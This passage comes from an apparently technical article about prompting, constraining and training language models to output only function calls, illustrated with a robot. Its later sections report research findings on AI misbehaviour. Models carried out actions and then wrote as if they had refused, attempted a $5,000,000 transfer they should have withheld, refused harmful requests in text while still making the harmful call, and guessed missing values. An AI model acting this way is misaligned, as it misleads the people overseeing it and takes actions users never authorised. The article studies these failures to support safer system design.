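Filling in arguments may be more sensitive to format. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on tasks such as slot filling, where a model picks out the values in a request, much as it has to find the 20 and the 30 for `move_to`. F1 scores, which combine the share of correct values a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, differed by 2 to 46 points depending on whether the output was JSON, XML or key-value pairs. The study compared these formats with one another, not with free prose. A developer whose model fills in the wrong values could therefore try another format before concluding that the model needs to reason in prose first.

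Some calls require calculation before the model can write them. Finding the halfway point between the door and the table takes two small calculations, which most current models can probably do without writing anything down. Planning a route around six obstacles is closer to a competition problem, and so is finding the cheapest of several combinations of flights, where a wrong step produces a valid call with the wrong values. For these harder goals, the maths results are a reasonable warning, especially for small open models without a reasoning trace.

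Calls that contain long texts are a separate risk. Lee and colleagues also had models write essays and other texts in LaTeX, and the quality fell by about 5 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, even when the judge saw the text without its markup. A reasoning trace didn't help for these texts, but writing freely first and then formatting in a second pass recovered much of the loss. They tested only LaTeX, so the loss for an email inside a JSON call could be smaller.

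A developer can measure the effect on their own goals fairly easily by adding a reasoning field before the arguments and comparing the calls with and without it. The parser should accept both versions, and the output limit should leave room for the longer one. If the calls are the same, the field only adds cost and delay.

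## Asking, forcing and training compared

A developer can ask for an action-only format in the system prompt, force it by blocking every token that would break it, or train the model to write calls by default. Many systems combine these methods, which differ in what they guarantee and in the kind of access to the model they need.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Access it needs |
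|---|---|---|---|
| Asking (a prompt) | Nothing | Whether the reply parses and whether the call is right | The text of the prompt |
| Forcing (constrained decoding) | A finished reply fits the grammar | Whether the reply finishes and whether the call is right | Control over how the software picks tokens, or a provider's option for this |
| Training | Nothing, but well-formed calls become much more likely | The same as asking, and what the model unlearns | The model's weights, or a provider's training service |

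Anyone who runs an open-weight model can ask for a format, force it or train the model to produce it. With closed models, the provider decides which of these methods are available. In experiments on the format tax, Lee and colleagues could force OpenAI's models into several formats, but they could force Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast only into JSON. A developer who wants one Python-style call per line from those two models can ask for it but can't force it.

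### Masking one token at a time

Constrained decoding starts from a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. Suppose the robot can only move and turn, and calls omit the prefix `robot.` to keep the example short:

```
call    =  move_to(number, number)   or   turn(number)
number  =  one or more digits
```

The software then repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
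2. The software checks which tokens could still lead to a complete call, given the output so far.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the *mask*.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token from them.

In symbols, with $x_{<t}$ for the prompt and the output so far:

$$p_{\text{masked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ valid}]}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ valid}]}$$

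The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if a token passes the check in step 2 and 0 otherwise. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary to scale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Now suppose the goal is to move the robot to (20, 30), and the model would prefer to explain. The probabilities are invented:

| First token | Model's probability | Valid? | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
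| `You` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `To` | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| `turn` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.60 |
| `move` | 0.04 | Yes | 0.40 |

Without the mask, the reply would probably begin "You can", but the mask forces it to begin with a function name. If the software always picks the most likely token, that name is `turn`. The grammar then allows only an opening bracket, digits and a closing bracket, so the result might be `turn(56)`. This command turns the robot to face (20, 30) but doesn't move it there.

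This output was certain to parse because every step leaves text that can still become a complete call, and the grammar allows the end marker only after the closing bracket. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves in general that masked output fits the grammar if generation finishes. A reply that hits its length limit halfway through a call, however, is still broken. The grammar also doesn't encode the goal, so `turn(56)` and `move_to(30, 20)` are as acceptable as `move_to(20, 30)`.

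Most of the engineering effort goes into step 2. A parser reads whole symbols, such as a function name or a bracket, while a model writes pieces of words. One token might be `_to(`, which contains the end of a function name and the start of its arguments. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in such software.

### How the mask changes the model's choice

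The robot turned because the mask looks only at whether a token *can* begin a call. It ignores how likely the model was to continue it as one. Suppose the model had mostly meant `turn` as the start of a sentence, "turn the robot towards the goal", and would have written a bracket after it only 5% of the time. After `move`, it would have continued with `_to(` 90% of the time. If the rest of each call is always valid, the complete outputs compare as follows:

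| | First token | Continues as a call | Whole call | Share of the model's valid outputs | Share under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `turn(...)` | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8% | 60% |
| `move_to(...)` | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 | 92% | 40% |

Without the mask, 92% of the valid calls this model would write move the robot. With the mask, 60% of its calls turn the robot instead. The mask allowed a word that was probably the start of a sentence, then allowed only continuations that made it a call.

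*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example. A grammar accepts 17 strings: 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1. If the model finds every digit equally likely, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. But the mask allows both digits at the first step, so half of all outputs begin with 0. Those outputs can only end up as 00000, which therefore has a probability of 1/2.

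Sampling complete replies and discarding the invalid ones would avoid this distortion, but in the robot example only 3.9% of replies are valid calls, so the software would need about 26 attempts on average. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program that estimates, for each allowed token, how likely the model is to finish with valid output, and uses these estimates to adjust the probabilities. Their method came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They tested it on database queries and formulas about binary numbers, so the benefit for function calls is unknown.

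A good prompt also reduces the distortion. Forcing works best when the prompt has already made the model likely to write a call, because the mask then blocks little probability and changes little. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found a threshold for this effect in small Qwen3 models that had to name a tool or decline to use one. On requests where declining was right, the harm from the mask was unrelated to the blocked probability below about 0.48 and rose steeply above it. In the robot example, the mask blocks a probability of 0.90 at the first step, well above that threshold.

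### What forcing adds to a call

If the mask only repairs the format, models that already write well-formed calls should gain nothing from it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested this with simple Python requests from BFCL, running each model with and without an enforced schema:

| | Valid format, free | Valid format, forced | Right call, free | Right call, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
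| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Llama and Mistral gained nothing from the constraint. Qwen3-8B gained 15.5 points in validity but only 5.5 in correct calls, so about two thirds of the newly readable calls were apparently wrong. Gains are larger for models that break the format more often. On BFCL's user-contributed requests, Dang and Ermon raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% by constraining it. With random sampling, which ruined most of the unconstrained replies, the constraint raised accuracy from 22.3% to 69.0%.

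Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, shows which errors this method can repair. The study gave five models with up to 4 billion parameters 14 tasks each, and every model reached 100% valid output under constraint. Without the constraint, two of the models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98". The constraint allowed only numbers there, and the numbers were right. Another task required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search, and the constraint didn't change this because the schema accepted a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under constraint and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

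That email is worse than a broken reply in one respect, because the software would have sent it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) similarly argues that constraints help when they remove syntax errors but hurt when they turn visible format failures into valid wrong decisions. If a robot's model replies "You can create a robot with...", the robot doesn't move, and its log shows why. With a mask, the same confusion makes the robot move. A developer who forces the format could record how much probability the mask blocks and treat a high value as a warning.

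The guarantee also covers only what the grammar expresses. Google Calendar's documentation limits `maxResults` to 250, but *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) points out that this limit appears in the English description and not in the schema, so a mask built from the schema allows 5,000. Software may also enforce a schema only partly. *DConstrain* (2026) examined 305 schemas that its own constraint system had rejected. For 124 of them, XGrammar, a widely used library for constrained decoding, accepted JSON that broke the schema. These were difficult cases, so the share for ordinary function lists is probably much lower.

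A mask can even prevent function calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) traces a fault in a working system whose model had stopped using its tools without any error message. The developers had required a JSON schema for the final answer. The model had learned to begin each tool call with a special tag, but the JSON grammar blocked that tag from the first token on, so the model filled in the schema without looking anything up. Li and colleagues fixed this by using two passes. The model first calls tools freely, then writes the answer under constraint.

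Speed is a smaller concern than it used to be. Verma measured slowdowns by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on a current server. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines needed 2 to 5 seconds on average and 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema. Preparation time matters if a retriever picks different functions for each request, because the software must build a new grammar every time.

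Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost to format requirements (the "format tax") to the prompt, but Verma found that enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. Developers should therefore measure the loss on the model they use.

### Five strategies on 22 models

*LLMStructBench*, from February 2026, compares asking and forcing directly and also tests them together. Its 995 test cases are emails, such as support tickets, sick notes and equipment loans. The model has to copy details from each email into a JSON object, which is similar to filling in the arguments of a call. The benchmark tested 22 open-weight models through Ollama, a program for running models locally that can force output to be either JSON of any shape or JSON that fits a given schema. Prompts that gave guidance contained the schema and an example.

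| Strategy | Correct objects | Wrong values or extra keys | Missing keys or values | Failed replies | Best strategy for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 | 11 models |
| Prompt and any JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 | 3 models |
| Prompt and schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 | 8 models |
| Any JSON, no guidance | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 | None |
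| Schema, no guidance | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 | None |

Each strategy produced 21,890 replies, and one reply can contain several wrong or missing values. Forcing without asking did badly. A model given no description of the fields has to guess what belongs in them, and the mask allows any guess of the right type.

The prompt alone was best for half of the models. This ranking is based on a scoring system that gives 10 points for a correct object and deducts 1 for each wrong value, 2 for each missing value and 15 for each failed reply. Across all models, however, the prompt with an enforced schema scored 53,200 points, compared with 34,026 for the prompt alone. The prompt alone failed largely on the small Phi-3 models, whose scores weigh heavily in the total but affect only their own places in the ranking.

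Enforcing the schema on top of the prompt nearly eliminated failed replies, but wrong values rose by 46%. Part of this rise is harmless, because wrong values in a reply that can't be parsed aren't counted until the reply becomes readable. But this can't explain the results for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. With the prompt alone, it produced 433 perfect objects and at most one or two failed replies. With the schema enforced as well, no replies failed, but only 364 objects were perfect, and every faulty one contained at least one wrong value. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model improved, with faulty objects falling from 790 to 605, because it had often left out required keys.

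For a robot, a missing coordinate is less dangerous than an invented one. *LLMStructBench* recommends the combined strategy for small or unreliable models and the prompt alone for many others. In either case, it recommends checking the values.

### Training on calls

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities themselves. The developer collects goals $x$ with the right calls $y$, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase

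$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x)$$

In the robot example, training would raise the probability of `move` from 0.04 and lower that of `You`, because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1. After enough examples, the model writes a call even if the prompt doesn't forbid prose. But the probability of `You` never reaches exactly zero, so training can't guarantee that the model will always write a call.

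Xu and colleagues made their training data from templates in 2023. A person writes a goal and its call with gaps, and a program fills both with the same values:

```
Goal template    drive to ({x}, {y})
Call template    robot.move_to({x}, {y})
Filled in        drive to (7, 12)   ->   robot.move_to(7, 12)
```

A few templates can generate thousands of correct pairs, which teach the model the format, the function names and the order of the arguments. This training is the main reason the open models succeeded on the easier 2023 tasks. When the software gets a new function, developers have to train the model again, whereas with a prompt they only have to add a line.

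More recent training instead teaches models to read any function list in the prompt and mark their calls with special tags. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes this for K2 Chat, an open model with 65 billion parameters that is unrelated to Kimi K2. The first version of K2 Chat often did not follow the required call format. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on a public set of function-calling dialogues, with chat templates that let it alternate between calls and conversation. If a user asks for the news, the model writes a JSON call between two tags and later summarises the result in prose. They report that the calls became more consistent but give no score for the improvement.

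Training a model only on function calls can severely weaken its other abilities. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025) describes a robotics model that reads images and text. After a first round of fine-tuning on function calls, the model was much better at picking functions and filling in parameters, but it was "only able to handle function-calling tasks". The developers then had GPT-4o write ordinary replies to requests that needed no function and added these to the training data. They report that the final model kept its general conversational ability and scored 46.0% on a selection of BFCL tests, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-V3. They give no figures for how much of its other abilities the model lost or recovered.

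Some developers might welcome a model that can only write calls, since this is what an action-only prompt tries to achieve. But experiments with robot-control models suggest that such a model can lose knowledge it needs for choosing calls, as well as stop chatting. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained a vision model, Qwen3-VL, only on recorded robot movements. Its score on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about pictures, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had evidently stopped answering in a usable form. *ZeroVLN* (2026) avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of the answer options directly from two models trained for navigation, NaVILA and DualVLN. Both models were still close to chance on all seven benchmarks, so they had lost more than the habit of answering.

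Movement commands are further from ordinary language than function calls, so these losses are probably an extreme case. Mixing in general data doesn't reliably prevent them. It apparently worked for Pelican-VL, but in *TwinBrainVLA* an equal share of general questions about images did not prevent the decline. *FunReason* (2025), a method for fine-tuning on function calls, checks for such losses with two programming benchmarks and reports that it largely avoids them. A developer can also check for them with any test of abilities that the calls depend on, such as arithmetic or reading dates.

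### Rewarding a valid format

Fine-tuning shows the model correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each request, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Since a parser can check the format, many projects from 2025 and 2026 include format in the score.

*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enforces the ban on prose through scoring, giving no credit to a reply with any text beyond valid JSON, however good the call inside it is. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses a far more lenient parser, which also accepts JSON in code fences and Python-style quotation marks. This training doesn't discourage fences, so the model may still produce them and fail with a strict parser. Ideally, the scoring program should be as strict as the parser in the finished product.

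The main danger is that a model collects points for tidy but wrong calls. Projects limit this risk in different ways:

- *ToolRL* (2025) gives 1 point for the format and between −3 and 3 for the call, so a well-formed but completely wrong call ends up at −2.
- *MATCH* (2026) gives the format a small fixed weight and makes the correctness of the call the main reward.
- *CorrGRPO* (2026) scores the function, the parameter names and the values separately from the format, and counts a value only if its parameter name is right.
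- *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) gives 1 point if both format and answer are right and 0 otherwise.

The last rule leaves nothing to exploit, but a weak model may get zero for every reply at first and learn nothing. *Tool-R0* therefore rewards the format separately, so that the model earns some reward before correct calls become common. The project on small models reduced its reward for valid JSON to 0.125 once the model wrote JSON reliably, and gave 0.5 for the arguments, which were harder to learn.

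### When a prompt is enough

Forcing adds little when a model already follows the format almost every time, as with Llama and Mistral on BFCL. A prompt is also the obvious choice while the list of functions is still changing or if the provider offers no way to force the required syntax, especially if a failed reply causes only a short delay. Constrained decoding is easy enough to try first if a small model often breaks the format and the developer runs it on their own server. Training is worth the effort mainly if the model gets the calls themselves wrong, or if the company makes so many requests that a small trained model saves money over a large one.

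All three methods need *validation*, a check on the finished call before anything runs. Validation first checks the call against the schema, even after constrained decoding, because of gaps like those in XGrammar. It then applies rules that the schema doesn't contain. For the robot, a few lines of code can reject any position outside the room, which can stop it from driving into a wall. Validation can't determine whether the user wanted (20, 30) or (30, 20).

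If a reply fails, the software should first look for a usable call in it. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) replayed 100 stored replies through a program that collects every complete JSON call without repairing anything, and 92 passed BFCL's check. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, puts its calls in a fenced block instead of the tags its parser requires. As with Gemma's fenced maths answers, extracting the call takes less computation than generating a new reply.

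Only then is a *retry* worthwhile. If each attempt is valid with probability $v$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one valid reply in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - v)^k$$

If attempts were independent, three attempts with Qwen3-8B ($v = 0.845$) would give a 99.6% chance of at least one valid reply, while four attempts with the robot's model that tends to explain ($v = 0.039$) would give only about 15%. Real attempts aren't independent. With random sampling switched off, the same prompt normally produces the same reply, and Chavan found that small models repeated their format errors at different sampling settings. A retry should therefore include the error message, to make a different reply more likely.

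Retrying is safe only before any action has run. If the connection fails after the robot has moved, a second attempt might move it again, so the software should first check the robot's position.

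## When the request does not fit the format

An action-only prompt assumes that every request has a function call as its right answer, which isn't always true. Suppose the robot's prompt lists only `move_to` and `raise_arm` and forbids everything except calls:

| Request | What the user needs | What a model that obeys literally could write |
|---|---|---|
| "Switch off the lights" | To hear that the robot can't do this | `robot.raise_arm(100)` |
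| "Drive to the charger", with no position given | A question about where the charger is | `robot.move_to(0, 0)` |
| "Why did you stop at (20, 30)?" | A sentence of explanation | `robot.move_to(20, 30)` again |
| "Drive into the man at (20, 30)" | A refusal | `robot.move_to(20, 30)`, or a harmless call such as `robot.raise_arm(0)` |

All of these calls parse and fit the schema. The dangerous call in the last row is also the correct answer to an ordinary goal, so a program that checks only the call can't reject it.

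*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four labels for what a model should do at a given point: call a tool, ask for information, answer directly, or say that it can't answer. A strict action-only prompt allows only the tool call.

The model's one other option, on a very literal reading of the prompt, is to write nothing. An instruction to write only code doesn't require any code, and the empty list `[]` satisfies a format that requires a list of calls. But a program may well treat an empty reply as a failure and retry until it gets a call. Constrained decoding removes the option if the grammar requires at least one call.

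### "Point it out"

The prompts derived from BFCL's seem to contradict themselves here. The version in *Reasoning through Exploration* says "If none of the function can be used, point it out", and gives the same instruction for missing parameters. The next sentence is "You should only return the function call in tools call sections." A model can't point out a missing parameter by returning only a function call, unless one of the functions is for that. The prompt also requires a function call in every step, but ends by telling the model to "reject to answer" if the function can't solve the problem.

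The contradiction disappears if the ban on other text applies only to replies that contain a call. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of function calling in conversations, comes closer to stating this. Its format rule begins with "If you decide to invoke any of the function(s)", and the ban comes right after the format. If no function fits, the prompt tells the model to send the user a suitable message, such as a request for clarification. An edit to Llama Stack's default prompt also reduces the pressure to make calls. The prompt had said that the model "will need to make" them, and the edited version says that it "may or may not" need to.

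*MCPVerse* also lets the model reply in text, but only after it succeeds. The model must give a short summary when the problem is "fully solved" and otherwise "always return a function list". It must also try other ways if one fails, because "The answer does exist." That is reasonable in a benchmark whose authors checked that every task has a solution. In the robot's prompt, the summary clause would help with a finished drive but not with any of the four requests in the table. If the lights can't be switched off, the problem isn't solved, so the model would have to keep making calls.

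The program around the model matters as much as the prompt's wording. *MCPVerse* ends a run as soon as a reply contains no call. If the model broke the rule and asked where the charger was, the program would treat the question as the final answer, and the user could not reply.

### How BFCL scores a model that holds back

Patil and colleagues say that BFCL measures, among other things, the ability to abstain. Some of its items are single requests that none of the listed functions can handle, so the correct reply contains no call. Version 4 has 1,124 of these among its 5,106 items, according to EvalScope. They make up 10% of the overall score, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the leaderboard.

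A model can easily pass tests like these for the wrong reason. One that never called a function would get full marks on them and about 10 points overall, more than the lowest score LLM Reference listed in October 2026 (7.2). If a scorer checks only that a reply contains no readable call, it also counts a garbled call as abstaining.

In two of the four categories of BFCL's multi-turn tests, one turn lacks a function or value that the model needs, and the next turn supplies it. Under the benchmark's definition, the model should ask for what is missing and make no call. But Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scorer skips the incomplete turn. It did check that turn for eight days in the autumn of 2024, until the developers decided to assess only whether the model performs correctly once it has what was missing.

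In one item, a user wants to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company until the next turn. GPT-5.4 asked which company, placed the order after the user answered, and passed. Qwen3.6-27B correctly guessed Apple and bought the shares one turn early. It failed only because it made no call on the next turn, when the reference solution places the order. When a line in the prompt prohibited questions, GPT-5.4 tried to buy shares with the symbol PROM. The simulated exchange rejected the order, but GPT-5.4 still passed. A model that asks a second question usually fails the item, because the scripted user can't answer and a turn that lacks an expected call counts as an error.

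*UniACE* instead has a language model judge whether the agent "proceeds blindly" on such items. This gives the agent credit for asking a good question, but it makes the score depend on the judge.

### When models ask and when they guess

Liu and Han scored the skipped turn without a judge. Each incomplete item has a complete version, so they compared what a model did at the same point in both. In 223 of these pairs, the call at that point changes something, such as placing an order or moving a file. A good model attempts the call when the request is complete and doesn't when it is incomplete. Decision accuracy is the average of the rates at which a model gets each case right, so a model that always acts or always asks gets 50%.

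| | Acts when the request is complete | Holds back when something is missing | Decision accuracy | Official score on the incomplete items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% | 52.0% |
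| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

The models differ mainly in how often they hold back. GPT-5.4 does so most often, by a clear margin. It also has the highest decision accuracy, though its lead is small enough to be due to chance. Yet it ranks sixth of seven on the official score.

Only the two Gemma models received BFCL's prompt, which instructs models to point out missing parameters. The other five used native function calling without a system prompt. The Gemma models didn't withhold calls more often than the rest, so the instruction had no obvious effect, though a comparison between different models is weak evidence. They do seem to have treated it as permission to write text. Across all seven models, all but 15 of the roughly 970 turns with withheld calls contained some prose.

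Gemma 4 31B held back more often when Liu and Han added a short, more explicit instruction to ask before changing anything if a value or function was missing. It held back on 70.9% of the incomplete turns, up from 59.2%, and still acted on 95.1% of the complete ones, down from 97.8%. That is a good trade-off for a robot that could hit something. BFCL's official score did not reflect this benefit and fell in three of the four categories.

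The opposite instruction, to carry on without asking, made GPT-5.4 act more often in both situations. Its decision accuracy barely changed, but its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, mostly because it kept making calls on later turns instead of stopping. A developer who tuned an action-only prompt on this score would probably remove any encouragement to ask.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with the same kind of pairs, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. A model gets credit for a pair only if it completes the normal task and refuses or asks for clarification in the altered one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did both in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the normal tasks but held back correctly on only 59.1% of the altered ones.

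Two of their eight categories match the robot's first two problems. Averaged over the models, the success rate was 67% for pairs with a missing tool and 51% for pairs with a missing parameter. In BFCL, by contrast, all seven models decided slightly worse when a function was missing than when a value was. This may be because BFCL's other functions often provide a workaround. For example, a model without the function that moves a file can copy the file and delete the original. Liu and Han count this as a failure to ask in their main results, but many users would be happy with it. When models went ahead despite the missing function, they called it in only five of 343 attempts.

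In *AgentAbstain*, models were no more careful when a mistake would have consequences. They refused about as often on tasks that changed something (63.0%) as on tasks that only required a report (62.0%). In one case, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have held back, and were stopped only by the simulated account's low balance. The robot's developer therefore can't count on risk alone to make the model hesitate before a movement.

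### A user who wants an explanation

When the user asks why the robot stopped at (20, 30), the request conflicts with the developer's instruction to output only actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for models, ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so a model that follows it should keep to the format instead of explaining. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also lets developers restrict what the model does, but it says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. An action-only prompt prevents this unless it gives the model a way to tell users it can't help.

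A user's wording can unintentionally change the output format. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, some open models almost entirely stopped calling their tools when asked for only the answer. A request such as "explain what you are doing" could similarly lead the robot's model to reply in prose, which the parser would reject. The experiments had no rule against prose, so they don't show whether a model would follow such a rule or a user request that directly conflicts with it. A developer can find out by including some "why" questions in the tests.

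The cleanest solution may be for the software to send such questions to a second prompt that allows prose and contains the log of earlier calls. This requires a step that sorts the requests, which will sometimes send one to the wrong prompt.

### Refusing when the model has tools

Developers mostly train and test refusals in conversation, where a model declines in a sentence. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks that found none that scored both what a model writes and whether it makes the tool call.

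Recent studies have begun to measure both. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. They counted how often a model that had refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe call when it had tools. With ordinary wording, this happened for 10% to 52% of the refused requests, depending on the model. The last three columns show this share under different system prompts:

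| | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after all, neutral prompt | With safety reminders | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders in the system prompt helped every model, though some only a little. Encouragement to use tools made Mistral-7B much worse and Command R somewhat worse, but did not hurt the other three. An action-only prompt pushes a model much harder towards a tool call than such encouragement does, so its effect could be larger.

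Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figures don't mean that it chose its calls carefully. Wording may also explain some of the gap in all five models, because the requests in the version with tools named specific tools.

The models in this study could still refuse in words, so Gupta and colleagues didn't measure what happens when a model is allowed to write only calls. Taking away the usual way of refusing is unlikely to make refusals more common, but the size of the effect is unknown.

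Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested open-weight models and found that in 33.6% of harmful tool calls, the model refused in writing but made the call anyway. Under an action-only prompt, the refusal would disappear from the output and the call might well remain. Refusals in chat are therefore not evidence that the same model is safe when a parser reads its output. However, training models to refuse in plain text also reduced harmful calls in those that could still use tools normally, so refusing in text and avoiding harmful calls are partly linked.

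Long tasks may add to the problem. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process both images and text were less likely to refuse harmful requests when they used tools. One suggested cause is that the request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Repeating the original request before the final response helped somewhat.

For the robot, the software that checks the finished call has to prevent some of the harm. It can refuse to move the robot to any point where the sensors detect a person, whatever the model writes. Rules like this are harder to write for functions that send messages or payments, because the harm depends on the content.

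### Four ways to let the model out

A developer can give the model a legitimate way not to act. For the request to drive to the charger, the four common ones look like this:

| Remedy | Reply | Cost to the parser | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "no action" function | `no_action()` | Almost none, since it is an ordinary call | No reason, unless the software supplies one |
| An "ask the user" function | `ask_user("Where is the charger?")` | The software must show the question, wait, and pass the answer back | One more exchange, and perhaps needless questions |
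| An error value | `{"error": "missing_value", "field": "position"}` | A second format to recognise | A standard message instead of a specific one |
| Permission to answer in text | "Where is the charger?" | It must distinguish a message from a failed call | None, if the message is sensible |

An early example of the "no action" function appears in *GPT3.5 Function Calling*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, where one developer proposes a default function called `others` for any request outside the chatbot's subject. Such a function fits the existing format, so it works with strict parsers, constrained decoding, and APIs that force the model to make a call. If a retriever selects which functions to show the model, the software has to add this one every time, because its description will rarely resemble the user's goal.

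A bare `no_action()` doesn't distinguish a robot that can't switch off the lights from a model that refuses to hurt someone. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes and counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or not allowed. A model that says it lacks the right tool might have complied if it had one. A function such as `cannot_do(reason)`, with a short list of permitted reasons, easily preserves this distinction. An error value can also preserve it.

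*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) includes a complete definition of an `ask_user` function. It has one required argument, the question, and one optional argument for context. According to its description, the model should use it when a task is ambiguous or lacks details. The question is in prose, but the parser can read it because it is an argument in a well-formed call. This function solves the charger problem better than the others do, because the user learns exactly what is missing.

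The function works only if someone is there to answer. A robot working through a list of jobs at night would otherwise wait until morning, so its software needs a rule for unanswered questions, such as skipping the job after a few minutes. Models can also ask too much. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* warns annotators against choosing a request for information as the cautious default when the model already knows enough to act.

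Letting the model answer in text is the most natural option for the user, though it is the least convenient for the program. If the software treats any prose as a message to the user, it will also display replies in which the model chatted when it should have made a call. Requiring every reply to be either all text or all calls makes the two easy to separate, but doesn't show whether the text was appropriate.

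The robot's `ask_user` and `cannot_do` functions together cover three of the four requests in a single format. The fourth, a request for an explanation, needs a text reply, which can come from a second prompt or a function such as `tell_user`. Adding `tell_user` lets the model chat again, so the developer should check how often the model uses it.

### What a reviewer can't see

Someone who checks the robot's log afterwards sees `robot.move_to(20, 30)` and knows what the robot did, but not whether the user gave those coordinates or the model guessed them. Qwen3.6-27B's order for Apple shares has the same problem, because in a log it looks exactly like an order the user specified in full.

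Doing nothing is even harder to interpret. In *AgentAbstain*, 17.8% of the runs in which a model should have held back ended with no harmful action but also no clear refusal or question. For Kimi K2.5, the figure was 37.6%. Liu and colleagues don't count these runs as successes because the user can't tell what went wrong. A robot might stand still because its battery is flat, its parser rejected the call, or its model classified the request as dangerous, and each requires a different response from the person in charge.

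Written explanations would help, but a reviewer can't rely on them alone. In 2.6% of those runs, the model carried out the action and then wrote as if it had refused, so someone who read only the message would think nothing had happened. The reviewer needs to see the calls to know what the model did, and needs some account of its reasons to judge whether the action was appropriate.

An action-only system can keep most of this information without loosening the format. The software can store the user's request and the function list next to each call, so that a reviewer can check whether the 20 and the 30 appear in the request. It can also record every rejected reply, including the prose that the parser discarded. A required `reason` argument adds the model's explanation, which uses extra tokens and may be wrong, but the reviewer can compare it with the request.
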